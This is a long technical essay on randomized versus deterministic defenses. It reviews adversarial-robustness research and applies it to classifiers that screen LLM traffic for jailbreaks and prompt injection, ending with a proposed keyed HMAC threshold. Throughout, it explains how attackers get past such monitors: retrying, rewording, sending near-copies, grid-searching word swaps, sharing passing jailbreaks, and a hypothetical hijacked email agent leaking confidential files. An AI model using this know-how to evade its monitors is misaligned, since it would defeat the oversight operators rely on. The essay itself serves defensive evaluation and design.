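Attackers often do not need EOT. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks with ordinary projected gradient descent on five random defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. The attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against the rescaling defense, 200 gradient computations were enough, while the earlier attack had used 30,000. An attack with many small steps faces a new random draw at each step, so the noise averages out. EOT helped only when the defense was very random. Against heavy smoothing noise, it raised the success rate from 34.8% to 40.3%, with 1,000 gradient computations in each case.

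Adding more randomness can also make the classifier less accurate, so developers usually train it on randomly altered images. But a classifier that has learned to ignore the alterations behaves much as if they weren't there, so they no longer protect it. Gao and colleagues tested this on BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations to each image. Training on transformed images brought the classifier's accuracy back above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

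They also prove that this trade-off exists in a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centered on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the classifier checks whether the number is above 0. The defense adds random noise that averages 1. To adapt, the classifier moves its dividing line from 0 to 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give the following results:

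| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, classifier adapted | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Vote over many noisy copies | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the survival rate, shown in the last column. The noise raises this rate a little, but only because the classifier makes more mistakes before any attack. The share of all inputs that it gets right under attack falls from 69% to 61%. The vote removes these extra mistakes, and with them the apparent gain. Reporting only the survival rate could therefore make a worse classifier look more robust.

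### How DiffPure's score fell

DiffPure is much more random than the defenses that Gao and colleagues broke without EOT, and researchers have disagreed for years about how robust it is. Its designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that test, partly because its gradient computation depended on the quality of a numerical solver. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite two later evaluations that put the figure at about 46%.

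Yuezhang and Wei then ran the experiment most relevant to the argument of Lucas and colleagues. When a defense of this type used fresh noise for each image, its robust accuracy was 71.9% against an ordinary gradient attack and 59.3% against EOT. When the attacker and the defense used the same fixed noise, robust accuracy was 23.7%. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, fixing the noise reduced robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

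EOT did much worse than an attack that knew the noise because the attack that works best on average across draws of the noise is not the best one against a particular draw. Yuezhang and Wei compared the changes made by the two attacks on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was only 0.17.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, also found that the defense loses most of its robustness when the attacker knows every random draw. They compared a version that adds random noise only at the start with one that also adds noise at every cleaning step. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the first version lost almost all its robustness, but the second kept much of it.

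This could explain why the fixed version of DiffPure did so well in the experiment by Lucas and colleagues. They describe the starting noise as the only random part of DiffPure, but according to Liu and colleagues, the standard version also adds noise during cleaning. If resetting the seed fixed only the starting noise, the fixed version was still partly random. The attack may also have been weaker, since Lucas and colleagues report 88% for the random version, well above the figure DiffPure's designers reported.

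Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of the defense's robustness. Yuezhang and Wei regard the same gap as a failure of the attack, and count only the 23.7% as genuine. The distinction matters once the attacker can retry. With a single try, it makes little practical difference, because nobody can know the next random draw and the attack does fail more often.

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 59.6% with one submission per image and 41.7% when it had to withstand ten submissions. For 46.3% of the images, the attack succeeded on some submissions and failed on others.

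Retries caused errors even on unaltered photographs. DiffPure got 91% of them right on average, but only 77% were right every time they were resubmitted. If every image had a 91% chance of success, only 39% would be right on all ten tries. The actual figure is higher because the errors are concentrated in a minority of doubtful images. The formula *p*ᴺ therefore applies to individual inputs, and using a defense's average accuracy in it exaggerates the damage.

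Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the software that earlier researchers used to compute DiffPure's gradients. After they corrected the errors and allowed for resubmission, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies restored some of the lost accuracy, until they designed an attack that made subtle changes across many neighboring pixels.

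Tests can also make a random defense look weaker than it is. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes saving the images an attack produces and running the defense on them again. For one published attack, DiffAttack, the defense did substantially better on the second test than in the original results. One likely reason is that when an attack stops at the first wrong answer, that answer may be due to chance rather than a real weakness.

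Against a white-box attacker who can retry, random DiffPure therefore has a robust accuracy between 17% and 42%, and the version with fixed, known noise has about 24%. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed, but it suggests that fixing the noise gives such an attacker little or no advantage. Lucas and colleagues may be right that randomness is not worth having here, even though it helps much more against a single try than their experiment suggested.

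### Leaderboards and grid searches

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist attack, avoids these difficulties by excluding random models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) requires a "fully deterministic forward pass", so the same image must always produce the same output. Croce and colleagues argue that EOT is not always enough to expose a random model's weaknesses, and that random draws make the gradients noisy and the standard attacks much less effective. Robust accuracy also means something different when a model can change its answer between runs. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and say they will lift the rule if someone develops a reliable standard test. The exclusion therefore reflects what they can measure, and is only weak evidence that random defenses fail.

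Lucas and colleagues use determinism to check whether a gradient attack misses errors. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, far too many to search exhaustively. Their test, Subspace Grid-sweep, picks one to six directions in which to change the image and divides each into evenly spaced steps. The model then classifies the image at every combination of steps within the distance limit. With six directions and nine steps in each, there are up to 531,441 versions of one image. The tester also runs the gradient attack in the same directions. If the grid contains errors that the gradient attack cannot find, the defense is probably hiding its weak spots rather than removing them.

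They tested this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with 20 restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On the defended classifier, a single run of the attack found 63% of the vulnerable images, 20 restarts found 91%, and the grid found 95%. With six directions, 20 restarts found 83% and the grid found 100%.

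k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic, so a fixed defense can hide its weaknesses too. The advantage is that a tester can discover this with a simple search. On a random defense, a correct answer at one point of the grid might be luck. With the 299 runs per point that it takes to show a miss rate below 1%, the largest grid would require about 159 million classifications for a single image.

A developer could similarly test a fixed text monitor, for example by choosing six words in a known attack, listing nine options for each, and scoring all 531,441 versions. This would not cover every rewording, but it would show whether any of these word swaps gets the attack past the monitor.

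### How much of this applies to language models

Most of this evidence comes from white-box attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word, so gradients are less directly useful against text. Most people who attack a hosted chatbot also don't have its gradients. White-box results are more relevant when the operator uses a monitor that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard 3, because an attacker can study a copy of it.

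Both groups of critics accept that randomness helps against attackers who learn from queries. Lucas and colleagues say that it increases robustness to query-based black-box attacks, but they count this as a drawback because evaluators use the same attacks to expose obfuscated gradients. In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues write that random defenses make black-box attacks harder, especially when the attacker has few queries, but that they found no evidence of a benefit in the white-box setting. They recommend using randomness in new ways, such as splitting a task into independent parts so that an attack has to work on all of them.

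The retry attack, however, applies fully to language models, because the attacker only needs to see whether an attempt succeeded. Models that sample their answers are vulnerable to it even without a random defense, as Larsen's repeated runs showed. Making the monitor deterministic does not stop people from retrying against the model itself, but it ensures that an exchange the monitor has blocked once will be blocked every time.

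Prompt injection is harder for the attacker, who often can't see whether an attempt worked and has to get each copy in front of the model. The attacker can still get many draws by sending the same email to many people, as in the example of the 1,000 assistants.

Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a random defense also test a deterministic version of it. This is good advice even for an operator who plans to keep the randomness. Testing the fixed version shows how well the defense holds up when the attacker knows the random draw, as such testing did for DiffPure. The operator can then resend the strongest attacks to the random version to see how many tries they need to succeed.

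## The case for random defenses: no fixed target for the attacker

The main argument for randomness comes from game theory, and the game of matching pennies illustrates most of it. Two players show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads loses every round once the opponent notices, but a player who flips the coin wins half the rounds on average, even if the opponent knows about the flipping.

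### A coin flip between two monitors

Suppose an operator has two monitors, A and B, and both block a certain attack in its original wording. The attacker can get it past A by rewriting it as a poem and past B by misspelling the key words, but no version gets past both. The chance that an attempt passes is then:

| | Attacker sends the poem | Attacker sends the misspelled text |
|---|---|---|
| Operator always uses A | 100% | 0% |
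| Operator always uses B | 0% | 100% |
| Operator flips a coin for each text | 50% | 50% |

If the operator always uses A, an attacker who knows this sends the poem and always gets through. With the coin flip, the poem and the misspelled text each pass half the time, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense except how the coin lands. A biased coin would be worse for the operator. If the operator used A with probability *p*, the poem would pass with probability *p* and the misspelled text with probability 1 − *p*, and the attacker would send whichever was more likely to pass.

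Without the coin, neither side can settle on one choice. If the operator uses A, the attacker sends the poem. The operator then switches to B, the attacker switches to misspelling, and so on. In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing alone, so this game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. Its only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random.

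### What the proofs say about classifiers

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument to two-class classifiers. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker can change every input by a limited amount. The paper proves that no equilibrium exists when both sides are deterministic. The best attack changes only inputs near the decision boundary, pushing them across it. The defender's best reply is to swap the labels in the zone those inputs came from, which means the original attack is no longer the best one.

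The proof assumes a penalty on the attacker for changing inputs, based on either how many inputs change or how large the changes are. Pinot and colleagues say this penalty could represent limited computing power or the need to avoid detection. They also show a simple case without the penalty, in which the attacker loses nothing by making pointless changes and the two sides do reach an equilibrium.

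Their second theorem is that, for any deterministic classifier, there is a random mixture of classifiers that does better against the worst attack. The defender sometimes replaces the original classifier with a second one, which is the best reply to the best attack on the first. The attacker's penalty for changing an input matters here too. Suppose it is 0.3 of the value of a success. Against the original classifier alone, a successful attack is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the defender uses the original 80% of the time, an attack that fools only the original is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An attack that fools only the second classifier is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker won't try it.

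Pinot and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They trained one classifier by adversarial training, which means attacking the training images and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. They trained a second classifier on images altered to fool the first, then chose between the two at random, with an 80% chance of using the first. Under a gradient attack, this mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83%.

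Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, remove the penalty and let the attacker randomize too. They prove that the game then always has an approximate equilibrium, and an exact one under further conditions, such as a finite set of classifiers. It also makes no difference which side reveals its strategy first. A defender with the best possible mixture can therefore publish the probabilities and keep only the random draws secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

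Their example uses numbers as inputs. Half the inputs are 0 and belong to the negative class. The rest are split equally between −1 and 1 and belong to the positive class. The attacker can shift any number by up to 1. One classifier labels numbers below −0.5 positive, and the other labels numbers above 0.5 positive. Under attack, either classifier alone gets every input wrong. If the defender flips a coin to choose between them, the attacker has to guess whether to shift each 0 up or down, and the error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

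The practical gain was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues' mixtures beat adversarial training by a little over one percentage point. Training two models took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and Meunier and colleagues warn that the experiments required so much computation that it was hard to draw precise conclusions. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a training method that needs less computation and proved that an idealized version of it converges to an equilibrium.

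### Why the first test overstated the gain

The improvement from 42% to 55% disappeared under a better attack. Pinot and colleagues had followed the usual advice for testing random defenses and attacked the average over the draws, which they could compute exactly because they used only two classifiers. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack can fail even when an easy attack exists.

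They prove the point for linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Attacking the average of several linear classifiers amounts to attacking an imaginary classifier somewhere between them, and the resulting input may fool none of the real ones. In the example of the two monitors, this would be like sending a text that is half poem and half misspelling. Both monitors might block it, while a text that was all poem or all misspelling would pass half the time.

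Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, looks for an additional change that fools the current one, and keeps the change if the average accuracy does not go up. They rebuilt the defense of Pinot and colleagues with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Its robust accuracy was 61.1% against the averaging attack and 40.7% against theirs. The adversarially trained classifier alone scored 45.7%, so adding the second classifier made the defense less robust. They found the same pattern with five network designs and four image datasets.

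In another test, they took three published classifiers that had been trained to have different weaknesses. Each withstood about 87% of the attacks designed for the others and none of those designed for itself. An attack designed for one would therefore leave a random choice among the three about 58% accurate. Their attack reduced the accuracy to 14.9%, which it could only do by finding changes that fooled several classifiers at once. This matters when choosing monitors for a random defense, because even if attacks on monitor A usually fail against monitor B, other attacks may beat both.

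Researchers are still improving these attacks. Heredia, Négrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, present another one designed for random mixtures.

### When a random choice helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers beats the better of the two. Suppose a tester takes 100 attacks and finds out which ones an attacker could reword to get past monitors A and B:

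- 20 can pass both monitors with the same rewording.
- 20 can pass either monitor, but need a different rewording for each.
- 10 can pass only A, and 10 can pass only B.
- 40 can pass neither.

Either monitor alone lets through 50 attacks. With a coin flip, the first 20 always pass, and the next 40 pass half the time, for an average of 40. In general, if *a* and *b* are the shares of attacks that can pass each monitor, and *m* is the share that needs a different rewording for each, the coin flip lets through

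½(*a* + *b* − *m*) = ½(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.4.

The coin flip beats the better monitor only if *m* is larger than the difference between *a* and *b*. If B let through 75 attacks instead of 50, the difference would be 25 and *m* only 20, so the operator should always use A. If mixing two classifiers helps at all, even odds are best. The 80/20 split that Pinot and colleagues used was therefore a sign that their mixture might not help, at least against attackers who face no penalty.

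The possible gain is also limited. Choosing at random among *k* equally weak classifiers can at best divide the attacker's success rate by *k*. Real mixtures fall far short of this bound because a change that fools one classifier tends to fool others too, which keeps *m* small.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained classifiers specifically for random use. Choosing at random among four of them gave a robust accuracy of 52.1% on CIFAR-10, against 48.7% for a single adversarially trained classifier of the same design. This is the best experimental result for random ensembles. A deterministic ensemble that combined the outputs of four classifiers was equally robust, but it needed four times as much computation because it ran all four on every image. Averaging outputs can also make an ensemble easier to attack than its weakest member, which can't happen with random choice.

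Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the condition to any number of classifiers. For each input, they take the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool using a separate change for each, and subtract the largest share that a single change could fool. They call this difference the matching penny gap. If the defense picks a classifier at random, its error rate under attack is the classifiers' average error rate under attack minus the average gap across inputs.

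In their most favorable example, the attacker can fool every classifier in an infinite family, but each needs a different change. Each classifier alone is always wrong under attack, but a random choice among them is practically never wrong. When the classifiers have parallel decision boundaries, the gap is zero and a random choice is no better than the best member. The random threshold in the running example has no gap either, because the rewording with the lowest score is the best attack at every threshold.

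### Fixed rules that do at least as well

An operator with two monitors can also run both and combine their answers. A rule that blocks a text if either monitor blocks it would let through 20 of the 100 attacks. A rule that blocks a text only if both do would let through 60. The average of 20 and 60 is 40, the same as for the coin flip.

False alarms average out the same way. If A wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and B wrongly flags a different 2%, the strict rule flags 4%, the lenient rule flags none, and the coin flip flags 2%. The coin flip is always halfway between the two fixed rules, so at least one fixed rule is as good or better, however the operator weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

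Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that this holds for any random classifier with two classes. The random classifier flags each input with some probability. A fixed classifier can instead flag every input whose probability exceeds a cutoff. The average error of these fixed classifiers, over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, is no higher than that of the random classifier, so at least one of them does as well or better. In the number example of Meunier and colleagues, the best fixed rule is to answer "negative" every time. It gets half the inputs wrong, while the coin flip gets three quarters wrong.

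This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who proved that a random mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. The results differ because Pinot and colleagues assume a penalty for each change the attacker makes, whether or not it works, and the later proof does not. With that penalty, lowering the odds of success can make an attack not worth trying.

There are three situations in which a random defense might still be preferable:

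- **A strict limit on false alarms.** If the operator can tolerate at most 2%, the strict rule is out, and the lenient one lets through 60 attacks against 40 for the coin flip. Adjusting the monitors' thresholds might be a better solution.
- **Computing cost.** The fixed rule may have to run every monitor on every text, while the random one runs only one.
- **More than two classes.** Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and found that randomization can significantly reduce the lowest achievable error. This matters little for a monitor that only allows or blocks.

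Combining every possible draw is impractical when the randomness is noise with endless possible values. Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by making a number of draws in advance, keeping them forever, and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The attacker may know all the draws. Their theorem requires a finite set of possible changes to each input, and the number of draws it needs is

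*t* = (100 / *η*²) · ln(*K* / *δ*),

where *K* is the number of changes available to the attacker, *η* is the margin by which the random classifier must beat a coin flip, and *δ* is the tolerated risk of a bad set of draws. Suppose the attacker can choose among 531,441 rewordings, as in the earlier example with six words and nine options for each. With a margin of 0.1 and a risk of 1%, the formula gives about 178,000 draws. The constant of 100 is generous, and a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality reduces the number to about 1,100. That is still a lot of monitor runs for each text.

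The theorem protects an input only if the random classifier is right on it by a clear margin, whatever the attacker does. With a margin of 0.1, the classifier must be right more than 60% of the time. In matching pennies it is right exactly 50% of the time, so the theorem gives no protection. If the operator flips the coin 101 times in advance and takes a majority vote, the monitor that came up more often wins, and the attacker faces only that monitor from then on. In that case, the operator needs the strict rule instead.

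Far fewer draws were enough in practice. Ahmadi and colleagues fixed the random parts of 11 image classifiers in advance and took a majority vote. The vote classified 63.0% of images correctly under a gradient attack, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. But they also trained each classifier to work with its own fixed draw, which the theorem does not cover and which may explain the good result.

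### Holes that attackers can reuse

A second argument for randomness is that a text that passes a fixed monitor once will pass every time until someone changes the monitor. This argument applies even if the defender doesn't have several monitors with different weaknesses. An attacker might use 1,000 queries to find such a text and then post it on a forum, where a thousand readers could each use it successfully on their first try. If the monitor were random and the text passed with probability 0.2, only about 200 of those first tries would succeed.

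The difference between fixed and random defenses is greatest for attacks that need many successes. Suppose an attacker has taken over a company's email agent and wants it to send out ten confidential files, one at a time, with a monitor checking each message. An attacker who has practiced on a copy of a fixed monitor can prepare ten messages that are certain to pass. With a random monitor, the attacker can only use practice to find the messages most likely to pass. If each of these passes independently with probability 0.2, the chance that all ten pass is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

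However, this depends entirely on what happens after a block:

| Consequence of a block | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|
| The attack ends | Succeeds about once in 10 million attempts |
| The attack ends at the third block | Succeeds about once in 221,000 attempts |
| The attacker must start again from the first file | Needs about 12 million messages on average |
| None, so the attacker resends the message | Needs 50 messages on average |

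If attackers can retry without penalty, each file takes five tries on average, so ten files take 50. The readers of the forum would also need only five tries each. The same random monitor can therefore be a nearly perfect defense or a minor nuisance, depending on the response to a block. The argument also assumes that the attacker can't find a text that passes on every draw, such as one that scores below 0.4 in the running example.

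Being predictable can also hurt a defender who is still learning what to block. *Strategic classification* is the study of classifiers whose subjects alter their inputs to get the answer they want. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that the best random classifier can beat the best deterministic one. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) gives an extreme example where exactly one of many candidate rules is correct and the defender learns from mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least 999 mistakes, because the adversary can predict the learner's next rule and choose a case that reveals as little as possible. A learner that picks at random among the rules it has not yet excluded makes at most about ten mistakes on average.

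### One submission per draw

The proofs about mixtures of classifiers all measure a random defense by its chance of failing on a single submission. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues let the attacker send unlimited queries while preparing an attack, but count only the average error of the final attempt. They explicitly leave aside the repeated attempts that Lucas and colleagues studied. The two groups use different measures rather than disagreeing about the mathematics, and the right measure depends on whether the attacker can try again.

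The example of the 100 attacks shows how quickly retries use up the advantage. Of these attacks, 20 pass the coin flip every time and 40 pass half the time, so after *N* tries the expected number that have got through is

20 + 40 · (1 − 0.5ᴺ).

The coin flip lets through 40 texts after one try, 50 after two and 55 after three. A single fixed monitor lets through 50 however often the attacker tries, so the coin flip is better for one try, equal for two and worse for three or more. With unlimited tries, the coin flip lets through 60, as many as the lenient rule. The strict rule, which blocks a text if either monitor does, still lets through 20.

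The assumption of one submission per draw is realistic for an agent whose operator shuts it down and investigates after the first block. Operators can bring other systems closer to this assumption by making sure that resending a text does not produce a new draw.

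## A middle position: fixed for each input but secret from the attacker

A keyed defense computes each random draw from the text and a secret key, so resending a text never produces a new draw.

### How to compute the draw

The calculation uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed number of bits that look random. The standard function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing one character of the text changes about half of them. Anyone can compute an ordinary hash, so a threshold derived from the text alone would not be secret. HMAC, a standard way of combining a hash function with a key, solves this:

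HMAC(*K*, *x*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ *a*) ‖ *x*)).

Here *H* is the hash function, *K* the key and *x* the text, while *a* and *b* are fixed public constants. The symbol ⊕ means flipping the key's bits wherever the constant has a 1, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. For the example monitor, the steps would be:

1. The operator generates a random 256-bit key and stores it.
2. When a text arrives, the program computes its HMAC.
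3. The program reads the first 64 bits of the result as a whole number and divides it by 2⁶⁴, which gives a number *u* between 0 and 1.
4. It sets the threshold to 0.4 + 0.2*u*. If *u* is 0.7, the threshold is 0.54.
5. The monitor scores the text and flags it if the score reaches the threshold.

A defense that needs more randomness, such as one that alters many words before scoring, can seed a random number generator with the whole HMAC. Sharad and colleagues, whose image defense picks a new key for every query, stress that the generator should be cryptographic and its key hard to guess.

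If the threshold is redrawn at random for each request, an attack that scores 0.51 will almost always pass at least once in ten tries. With a keyed threshold, the same attack has a 45% chance of passing every time and a 55% chance of never passing.

An auditor who holds the key can recompute the threshold exactly on any computer, because HMAC involves no rounding. The score can still vary slightly between runs, so a verdict may change if the score is very close to the threshold. The log must preserve the text exactly, since losing a single space would change the threshold.

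### The price is permanent errors

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) argue in *ADS-C* for fixed noise in a different setting, where the aim is to stop people from copying a classifier. The attacker sends the classifier many images, collects the class probabilities it returns, and trains a new model on them. ADS-C distorts the probabilities to make the copy less accurate but never changes which class ranks highest. On CIFAR-10, the distortion reduced the copy's accuracy from 81.4% to 51.8% without reducing the original's accuracy.

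They point out that an attacker can remove noise drawn afresh for each query by repeating the query and averaging the answers. If the noise is independent, 100 repetitions reduce the typical error by a factor of ten. ADS-C computes its distortion from the input and a hidden model, so a repeated query returns the same distorted answer and averaging does not remove the distortion. Their experiments did not test this, because the attacker sent each image only once, but the argument is hard to dispute for exact repeats.

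The drawback appears in two optional versions of ADS-C that sometimes change the top answer, so that attackers cannot be sure which answers are genuine. One version applies the full distortion to a random share of inputs. It makes this choice once per input from a fixed seed, so the same images get the wrong answer every time. With a 10% share, the classifier lost 6.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The distortion also hurt an attacker who used only the top answers. The attacker's copy reached 38.5% accuracy instead of 47.0% because it learned the consistent errors.

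Ullah and Khojasteh say that a permanent set of wrong answers is arguably better than answers that keep changing. They add that an attacker could identify the wrong answers only with access to the undistorted classifier.

That reassurance does not apply to monitors, because a jailbreaker can see which attempts worked. An attack that passes the keyed monitor once will keep passing until the operator changes the key, so the attacker can post it on a forum for others to use. A harmless question that scores 0.45 also has a 25% chance of drawing a threshold that blocks it, and the user can then get an answer only by rephrasing it.

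The operator could make shared jailbreaks less useful by including the customer's account number in the hashed text. A posted jailbreak that scores 0.51 would then work for about 45% of the forum's readers, instead of all or none of them. But an attacker with ten accounts would get ten draws, and two customers who sent the same text could get different answers, which gives up one of the benefits of a fixed defense.

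### What cryptography can guarantee

Naor and Yogev (2014) proved in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* that a secret key can protect a fixed rule from an attacker who learns from its answers. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of approved email senders. It always returns "yes" for a member of the set, but to save memory it also returns "yes" for a small share *ε* of everything else. The usual analysis assumes that queries don't depend on earlier answers, but a spammer who tests addresses and studies the results might find many that the filter wrongly accepts.

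In their formal game, the attacker chooses the set and sends a series of queries, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. The attacker must then name an input that is neither in the set nor among the queries. The filter is secure if it wrongly accepts this input with probability at most *ε*.

They scramble every input with a keyed function before it reaches the filter. The function is a pseudorandom permutation, which no efficient program can distinguish from a random shuffle without the key. Each new input therefore lands in what looks like a random place, and the earlier answers do not help the attacker. The attacker's chance exceeds *ε* by at most a negligible amount, even if everything in the filter's memory except the key is public. Only the key takes extra memory, and the scrambling barely slows the filter on processors with built-in encryption.

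The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute, but no efficient program can reverse them with more than a negligible chance of success. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Naor and Yogev also prove that the assumption that one-way functions exist is necessary. Without them, an efficient attacker could defeat any filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory, even one that uses fresh randomness for each query.

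The guarantee covers only one new guess. If *ε* is 1%, an attacker who keeps trying new addresses will find one that the filter wrongly accepts after about 100 tries on average, and can then reuse it. For email, each attempt may require opening a new account, and the operator can block an address after abuse, but an attacker can reword a prompt with almost no effort.

A monitor also cannot scramble a text before scoring it, because it has to read the text. The key can hide the threshold, but the score still depends on the wording in ways an attacker can learn. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) discusses a similar problem in filters that put a classifier in front of an ordinary Bloom filter to save memory. Securing the ordinary filter does not secure the whole system, because an attacker can slightly alter an input the classifier wrongly accepts,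 or change the features the classifier relies on.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove that two keyed designs are secure. Both build on a filter in which the classifier sorts inputs into groups, each with its own Bloom filter. One design also passes a stricter test in which the attacker may decline to guess, which is more realistic because real attackers can wait until they are confident. With *ε* at 1%, the attacker gains 100 points for a correct guess and loses about 1.01 for a wrong one, so random guessing gains nothing on average. But these designs need a definite list of members to check inputs against, and no such list exists for harmful texts.

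### Near-copies bring back the retry attack

The most serious objection to a keyed monitor is that an attacker can make a trivial change to a text and send it again. Adding one space changes the HMAC completely, so the new version gets a new threshold, but its score barely changes. Sending ten near-copies therefore gives the attacker as many draws as sending the same text ten times to a monitor that picks a new threshold for each request. A text with 20 places where an extra space would make no difference has more than a million versions.

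Averaging returns too, because the share of near-copies that pass reveals the score. Ullah and Khojasteh did not test ADS-C against near-copies.

Diffix, a commercial product, has failed in this way. It answers statistical questions about private databases, such as how many people are aged 34, and adds noise to each count to protect individuals. To stop analysts from averaging the noise away, it computed the noise from a hash of each condition in the question, combined with a secret value. It also suppressed counts below a secret threshold, which was drawn around 4 and fixed for each group of people. This threshold closely resembled the example monitor's keyed threshold.

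In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) defeated Diffix partly by asking the same question in different ways. For example, adding the condition "age under 150" changes the question without changing who is counted, so it produces new noise. They also compared answers to related questions, which canceled the noise the questions shared. Some of the noise depended on which people were counted, so it revealed information about them.

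On four real datasets, the attack could infer a private attribute for at least 93% of people, with an accuracy of 93.3% to 97.1%. It needed a median of 304 queries per person. A version with fewer queries needed at most 32, but it worked on only 55.4% of people. A limit on queries would therefore have given little protection.

*Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that restricts the query language so tightly that analysts cannot write the same query in different ways. That version also includes a layer of noise that depends on the people counted and stays the same when the query's conditions change. An operator could copy the language restriction where inputs have a rigid format, such as a payment request with separate fields for the recipient and the amount, but not where inputs are in ordinary language, which allows too many rewordings.

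### Grouping similar texts

The equivalent of the second remedy would be to tie the threshold to a text's meaning instead of its exact wording. The simplest step is to remove punctuation and extra spaces and convert the text to lowercase before hashing, which defeats the most trivial changes. To catch rewordings, the operator could use an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The program would round these numbers and compute the HMAC of the result. Texts that round to the same list would share a threshold.

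Giving similar inputs the same threshold stops near-copies from getting new draws, but it gives the attacker a stable target again. If a group's threshold is 0.47, an attack that scores 0.51 fails however many spaces the attacker adds. But if the attacker can reword it within the group until the score falls to 0.46, it passes every time. The attacker can search for such a wording just as they would against any fixed monitor, because every answer depends on the same threshold.

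A small change can also move a text into a different group. If the attacker can write versions in three different groups that all score 0.51, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes. Smaller groups give the attacker more thresholds to try, while larger groups give the attacker more texts to search through under each threshold. The operator can choose a group size that balances these problems, but no size removes both.

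### If the key leaks

Anyone who has the key can compute the threshold for any text without contacting the monitor. If the monitor hashes the exact text, they can generate 1,000 near-copies of an attack and send only the one with the highest threshold, which will typically be about 0.5998. The monitor is then little better than one with a fixed threshold of 0.6, and the operator sees no suspicious series of failed attempts. Someone who also has a copy of the monitor can compute the scores and find texts that are almost certain to pass.

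The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a separate service that computes thresholds but never reveals the key. This does not stop insiders who can send requests to the service. In a similar case involving US state lotteries, an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association was convicted of installing software on the system that ran the draws and using what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

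Replacing a leaked key is easy, but it gives every text a new threshold, so some attacks that used to fail will pass.

### How outsiders can check the draws

Random decisions also raise the question of whether the operator drew them honestly. Logging the seed makes a decision repeatable, though the EU AI Act's logging rules don't require that. Without the seed, even full access to the software may not be enough to check a decision. For example, the US diversity visa lottery program took its random numbers from the operating system, so rerunning it would have produced different winners.

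A logged seed does not prove that the draw was fair, because the operator could have tried several seeds and recorded the one that gave the desired result. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. It works like a sealed envelope, since the operator fixes a value in advance without revealing it. For a keyed monitor, the procedure could be:

1. Before using a new key, the operator publishes a hash of the key, along with hashes of the monitor's weights and code. The hash does not give the key away, but the operator cannot later produce a different key that matches it.
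2. After that, an independent body publishes a random number, and the program includes this number with every text it hashes. The operator therefore cannot choose a key that gives convenient results for particular texts.
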